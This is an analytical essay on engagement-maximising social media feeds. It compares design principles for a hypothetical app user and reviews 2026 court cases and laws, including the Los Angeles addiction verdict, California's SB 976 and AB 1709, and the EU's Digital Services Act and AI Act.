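A company that gives up engagement may lose money to rivals that don't. If Maya's app stops at 40 minutes and she watches another company's pranks for the next 50, she is no better off and her app has lost advertising revenue. The losses can be large. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* cites experiments in which leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological feed reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50 per cent. But *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* reports that the trial of X's feed had only a mild effect on engagement, which wasn't statistically significant.

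Facebook's notifications and YouTube's tabloid videos show that a change can reduce use at first and increase it later. But participants in the workshop largely agreed that such reversals are rare. In 95 per cent of 200 tests, Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. A designer therefore can't assume that a change that reduces viewing time this month will eventually increase it. The participants did name changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. Companies also tend to stop tests that look bad early, so they would rarely discover that a large early loss could turn into a gain.

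A company that judges content by average viewing time can also overestimate how profitable gripping content is. Suppose that for every user like Maya, two others value a minute away from the app at 2 instead of 1. If clips hook people 98 per cent of the time, these two stay away and the company gets 89 minutes a day, all from Maya. If the clips hook nobody, all three open the app and the company gets 120 minutes in total. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend tracking how many people use a platform as well as how long they stay, because long visits by a shrinking audience are a warning sign.

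These are good commercial reasons to make an app more satisfying, but not to help Maya want it less. If she would happily go back to 20 minutes, an app that earns money from advertising loses revenue by helping her do so, however long the test runs. A subscription weakens the incentive to keep her at 90 minutes, since she pays the same either way, but the company still needs her to renew. Where all the companies in a market face the same pressure, a rule that binds them all would protect the ones that want to change.

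### Six versions of Maya's app

Suppose Maya installs the app on 1 January. Each position leads to a different design:

| Preferences or principle | Metric | Default | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted before | Days on which she got the lessons she asked for within 20 minutes | Cooking only, ending after 20 minutes | 1 July, which she chose at sign-up |
| What she would want without the app | Gap between the minutes users would choose and the minutes a waiting-list group would choose | Cooking only, starting at 20 minutes and following the waiting-list group's average | The first of every month |
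| What she wants after use | Minutes that she says the next morning she would choose again | Any clips, with a stop at 40 minutes | The first of every month, when her latest answer replaces the last |
| What she endorses on reflection | Share of her viewing that she approves of after learning how the feed works and spending two weeks away | A stop at 40 minutes until she has set her own figure | 1 April and 1 October, after each break |
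| What is good for her | Sleep, evening classes and time with friends, which she agrees to report to outside researchers | No new clips after 11 p.m. unless she changes the setting | Every three months, with the researchers |
| Limits on influence | Gap from the waiting-list group, and complaints about methods she hadn't accepted | No autoplay, and no use of tiredness to choose clips | 1 July, or sooner if the gap passes ten minutes |

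The review dates matter as much as the defaults. With monthly reviews, Maya could move from 40 minutes to 50 and then 60 under the third version, approving each step. The first version prevents this drift, but until July it would also block her from a half-hour bread-making course. The second depends on a waiting list that the company can't maintain forever. The fifth requires more personal information than many people would want to give an app, even through researchers.

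A designer who can't choose between these positions could turn autoplay off, stop the clips at 40 minutes unless Maya asks for more, and record what she says she wants on the first day. On 1 July the app would show her that answer beside her current one and ask which to follow. By then she may have forgotten that she originally wanted only 20 minutes. The sign-up page should also ask users whether they want the app to introduce them to new things. Tom might have said yes, and his app could then have played him an aria without going against his requests.

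## How courts and regulators are deciding the question

Courts and regulators usually ask narrower questions than whose preferences a product should serve, such as whether a company was careless, whether it misled people, or whether a state may restrict its feed. But the answers depend on how much weight they give a user's choices. For example, someone who sues because an app addicted her is denying that the hours she spent on it show what she wanted.

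### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these addiction claims to reach a jury came from a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call KGM. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The jurors awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

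The plaintiff's lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The trial court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content".

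The same clips can do more or less harm depending on how the app presents them, so design can be judged separately from content. In Kleinberg's model, pauses cut Maya's visit from 89 minutes to 52 without making the clips any less gripping. Content still matters, since endless scrolling would hook very few people if the material were dull.

Jurors in a negligence case decide whether careless design harmed the plaintiff, without having to decide what she really wanted. Negligence is therefore the legal route that comes closest to judging a product by what is good for its users.

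The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Meta says that teen mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, the companies also point to their parental controls and screen-time tools, and to the many other influences on how people behave online. Heavy use isn't the same as addiction. A teenager might spend three hours a day on Instagram because her friends are there, and the main psychiatric manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use, which supports the companies on most use but not all of it. A design can also harm users who aren't addicted, for example by keeping them awake.

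Critics can also object that the verdict rests on disputed science, because experiments in which people left social media found only small average gains in well-being. A small average is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and the jury had to consider only one person. It had to decide how she would have fared without the apps, which no experiment can show for a single person. Juries make similar judgements when they decide whether a speeding driver caused an injury, and in a civil case they need only find that the driver more likely than not caused it. But depression usually has more possible causes than a broken leg does, so the verdict is weak evidence about how feeds affect people in general.

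Meta and YouTube have both appealed the verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta argues that the case improperly bypassed Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Cases that ended in settlements

KGM's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the thousands of similar ones. No other test case in the Los Angeles group has produced a verdict. The next plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped the claims against Meta. Two more, aged 16 and 18, then settled with all four companies. Snap settled last, on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the next test trials should begin in March. She also reports that these two plaintiffs say they began using YouTube as early as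 age three, but the Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), citing court documents, says they started using the apps at 13 and 15.

The states' case against Meta also ended early, with a settlement eight days after the trial opened in California on 18 August. The states had accused Meta of preying on the vulnerability of young brains (Associated Press, *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability*, 2026) and of misleading the public about the risks. New York's attorney general said that Meta could pay the states up to $17.1 billion, while Meta put the total at about $18 billion. Part of the money depends on what rival companies do.

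International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* lists changes that Meta agreed to make in a settlement. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, restrictions at night and fewer notifications during school hours. They will also be able to choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm, and their parents will be able to make it the default. The settlement lets teenagers and parents state preferences that a feed based on behaviour could miss. No jury decided whether Meta had changed what teenagers want, because the case ended before a verdict.

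New Mexico's case against Meta relied more on claims of deception. In March a jury there imposed a $375 million penalty on the company after finding that it had misled users about how safe its platforms were for children, and a court later ordered it to pay $942 million and make its platform safer. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, but the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) shows that this penalty was for misleading people about their data, not for addictive design. Laws against deception assume that people's choices deserve respect as long as they have the facts, so a company can satisfy these laws by telling the truth, without changing its feed.

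### The feed as a mirror

California has also tried to restrict feeds directly. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms may not show such a feed to someone they know is under 18 without a parent's verified consent. They must also let parents limit their child's time on it, with a default of one hour a day.

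SB 976 makes an exception for posts or creators that the user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested. If Maya were 15, the app could show her videos from a cook she had asked to see, but it couldn't infer from her late-night viewing that she would like pranks. The law therefore lets platforms act on many of a minor's stated preferences, but requires a parent's consent before they rank posts by preferences inferred from the minor's behavior.

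Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the law violated their right to free speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, declined to block it. The Supreme Court had held in 2024 that platforms can express themselves by moderating content, but had left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The companies said their feeds conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the algorithms, not the companies, determine what will interest the user. He reasoned that platforms show someone cat videos because she has watched similar videos before, not because their executives think cats are good. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", unlike a ban on hate speech, which expresses a moral judgement.

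The image comes partly from the companies. Meta had said its message was that its services reflect users' "particular interests and preferences". In an earlier appeal ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) had also distinguished feeds that express a platform's own message from feeds that reflect "users' revealed preferences". Davila was more careful in using the word "perceived", because people may not want what they watch.

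But even if a feed perceived Maya's interests perfectly, the company's choice of weights could still determine which video she saw first. In the simplified ranking formula, the prank clip scored 3.00 and the cooking lesson 2.36, partly because a share counted for 10 points. If the company lowered that to 3, the lesson would rank first, with 2.22 to the clip's 2.16, even though Maya's interests and the predictions about her would be the same.

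The image also leaves out any effect the feed has on her over time. If six months of clips have raised her preferred viewing time from 20 minutes to 40, a feed that now gives her 40 is reflecting a preference it helped to create. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described feeds this way in October, telling the appeals court that they are "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). If feeds only reflected what children already wanted, the state would have much less reason to restrict them.

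Davila's conclusion may still be right, because something can change people without expressing anything. A supermarket that puts chocolate by the till may give its customers a habit, but it isn't telling them anything about chocolate. Davila also held that people at the companies didn't express a message by choosing to maximise engagement. So California can argue that feeds shape children's habits and still deny that feeds are speech, but it can't also claim that feeds only reflect what users already want.

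The companies face a similar problem. Saying that they deliberately cultivate people's tastes, as a magazine editor might, would strengthen their claim to be expressing themselves, but plaintiffs in the addiction cases could quote it against them. *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, describes a related trade-off. Lawyers had assumed that if Section 230 doesn't cover a platform's algorithm because it is the company's own work, the First Amendment should protect it as the company's own speech. On Davila's reasoning, a feed could have neither protection. This is consistent, because a company is responsible for many things it does that aren't speech.

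Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, criticises the ruling for making it harder for minors to find lawful content "they seemingly enjoy". This criticism treats enjoyment after using the product as a reason to keep providing it, and it would be a good objection on behalf of a teenager whose feed had led her to opera. Davila answered that minors can still search for whatever they like, but searching wouldn't have helped Tom find his first aria, because people can't search for something they have never heard of.

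Davila stressed that his ruling was preliminary and that new facts could change the result. Later in August he also refused to block the feed rules while the companies appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, will probably hear the case next spring.

### When parents can't consent either

SB 976 leaves the final decision to parents. From 1 January 2027, a newer California law, AB 1709, bars platforms from giving anyone under 16 an addictive feed or autoplay, even with a parent's permission. Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block it on 4 November, and as of 6 November no court had ruled on their challenges.

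TikTok's complaint describes a mother who has set a 30-minute limit for her 15-year-old and approves of a feed "introducing her daughter to new musicians and science educators". TikTok objects that neither of them would have any say, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). This is a much better argument than how long the daughter watches, because a parent who has looked at the app and set a limit has thought about what is good for her daughter. But the feed in this example also does more than reflect the daughter's existing tastes, since it introduces her to things she doesn't yet know she likes.

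To justify overriding the mother in TikTok's example, one would have to argue that few parents can judge what a feed will do, or that they give in because every other child in the class has one. College students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, which suggests that the second problem is real. A rule for everyone under 16 might help such parents, but it also overrides this mother, who has no such complaint.

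### European law and companion chatbots

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to the physical and mental well-being of adults as well as children. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations to its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission also thought users could dismiss TikTok's screen-time reminders too easily. TikTok disputes the findings. Unlike the Los Angeles jury, the Commission doesn't have to find that the app harmed any particular person, only that TikTok failed to deal properly with a serious risk.

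The European Union's AI Act comes closer to limiting how a system may change people. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Tom has bought opera tickets he wouldn't otherwise have bought, but they did him no harm. Maya's case is harder, because her app works even on people who understand it, and its makers may never have meant to manipulate her. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, which excludes being tired at eleven at night.

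Both bans also require that the technique distorted a decision, so they would be difficult to apply to a taste that changed a little each evening for six months. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design through consumer law, which protects adults too, but it has not yet been enacted.

Rules for companion chatbots have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026, a California law has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These rules should prevent some false beliefs but may not do much to limit chatbots' influence on users, since flattery worked just as well in Cheng and colleagues' experiment when people thought it came from an AI.

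### Immaturity, induced change or harm

The table compares what these laws assume.

| Law | What it assumes about users' choices | Does it require harm? | Does it cover adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Heavy use doesn't show that a product was good for someone | Yes, to the person suing | Yes, though KGM started as a child |
| Deception | Choices count if people have the facts | Not always | Yes |
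| SB 976 | A minor's behaviour isn't enough, but a parent's consent is | No | No |
| AB 1709 | Neither a child's choice nor a parent's is enough | No | No |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms must consider well-being as well as use | No, a serious risk is enough | Yes |
| AI Act | A choice doesn't count if manipulation impaired it | Yes, actual or likely | Yes |

None of these laws requires proof that a product changed what someone wants, and the negligence cases depend on harm. Suppose a boy has always loved football videos, and autoplay keeps him watching them until three in the morning. He could argue that careless design harmed him, even though his taste hasn't changed. Tom's taste changed completely, but without harm he would have nothing to sue for.

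However, harm can't explain why California's feed rules apply only to minors. The evidence of self-control problems in the phone experiments came from adults, and a feed can keep a 30-year-old awake as easily as a 17-year-old. The law normally lets adults do things that are bad for them, provided nobody has deceived or coerced them, but it doesn't give children the same freedom. Immaturity therefore explains why the law doesn't treat a minor's choice as decisive, but it doesn't show that a feed is harmful. To show harm, the California legislature relied on evidence about minors in general, including links between social media use, poor sleep and depression.

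A product's effect on what people want matters mainly as a reply to the defence that users chose to keep watching, since a company can't justify its conduct by pointing to a want it helped create. The argument is as strong for adults as for children, but American law has rarely used it for adults, partly because a child's age is already a reason to discount her choice.

The law's reliance on age causes a problem when a child grows up. A girl might start watching YouTube at three, as the plaintiffs in the autumn case reportedly did. Under SB 976, her viewing habits aren't sufficient reason to give her a personalised feed while she is a minor. Once she turns 18, the platform can build one from the same habits without asking her parents, and California will treat her decision to keep watching as an adult's choice.
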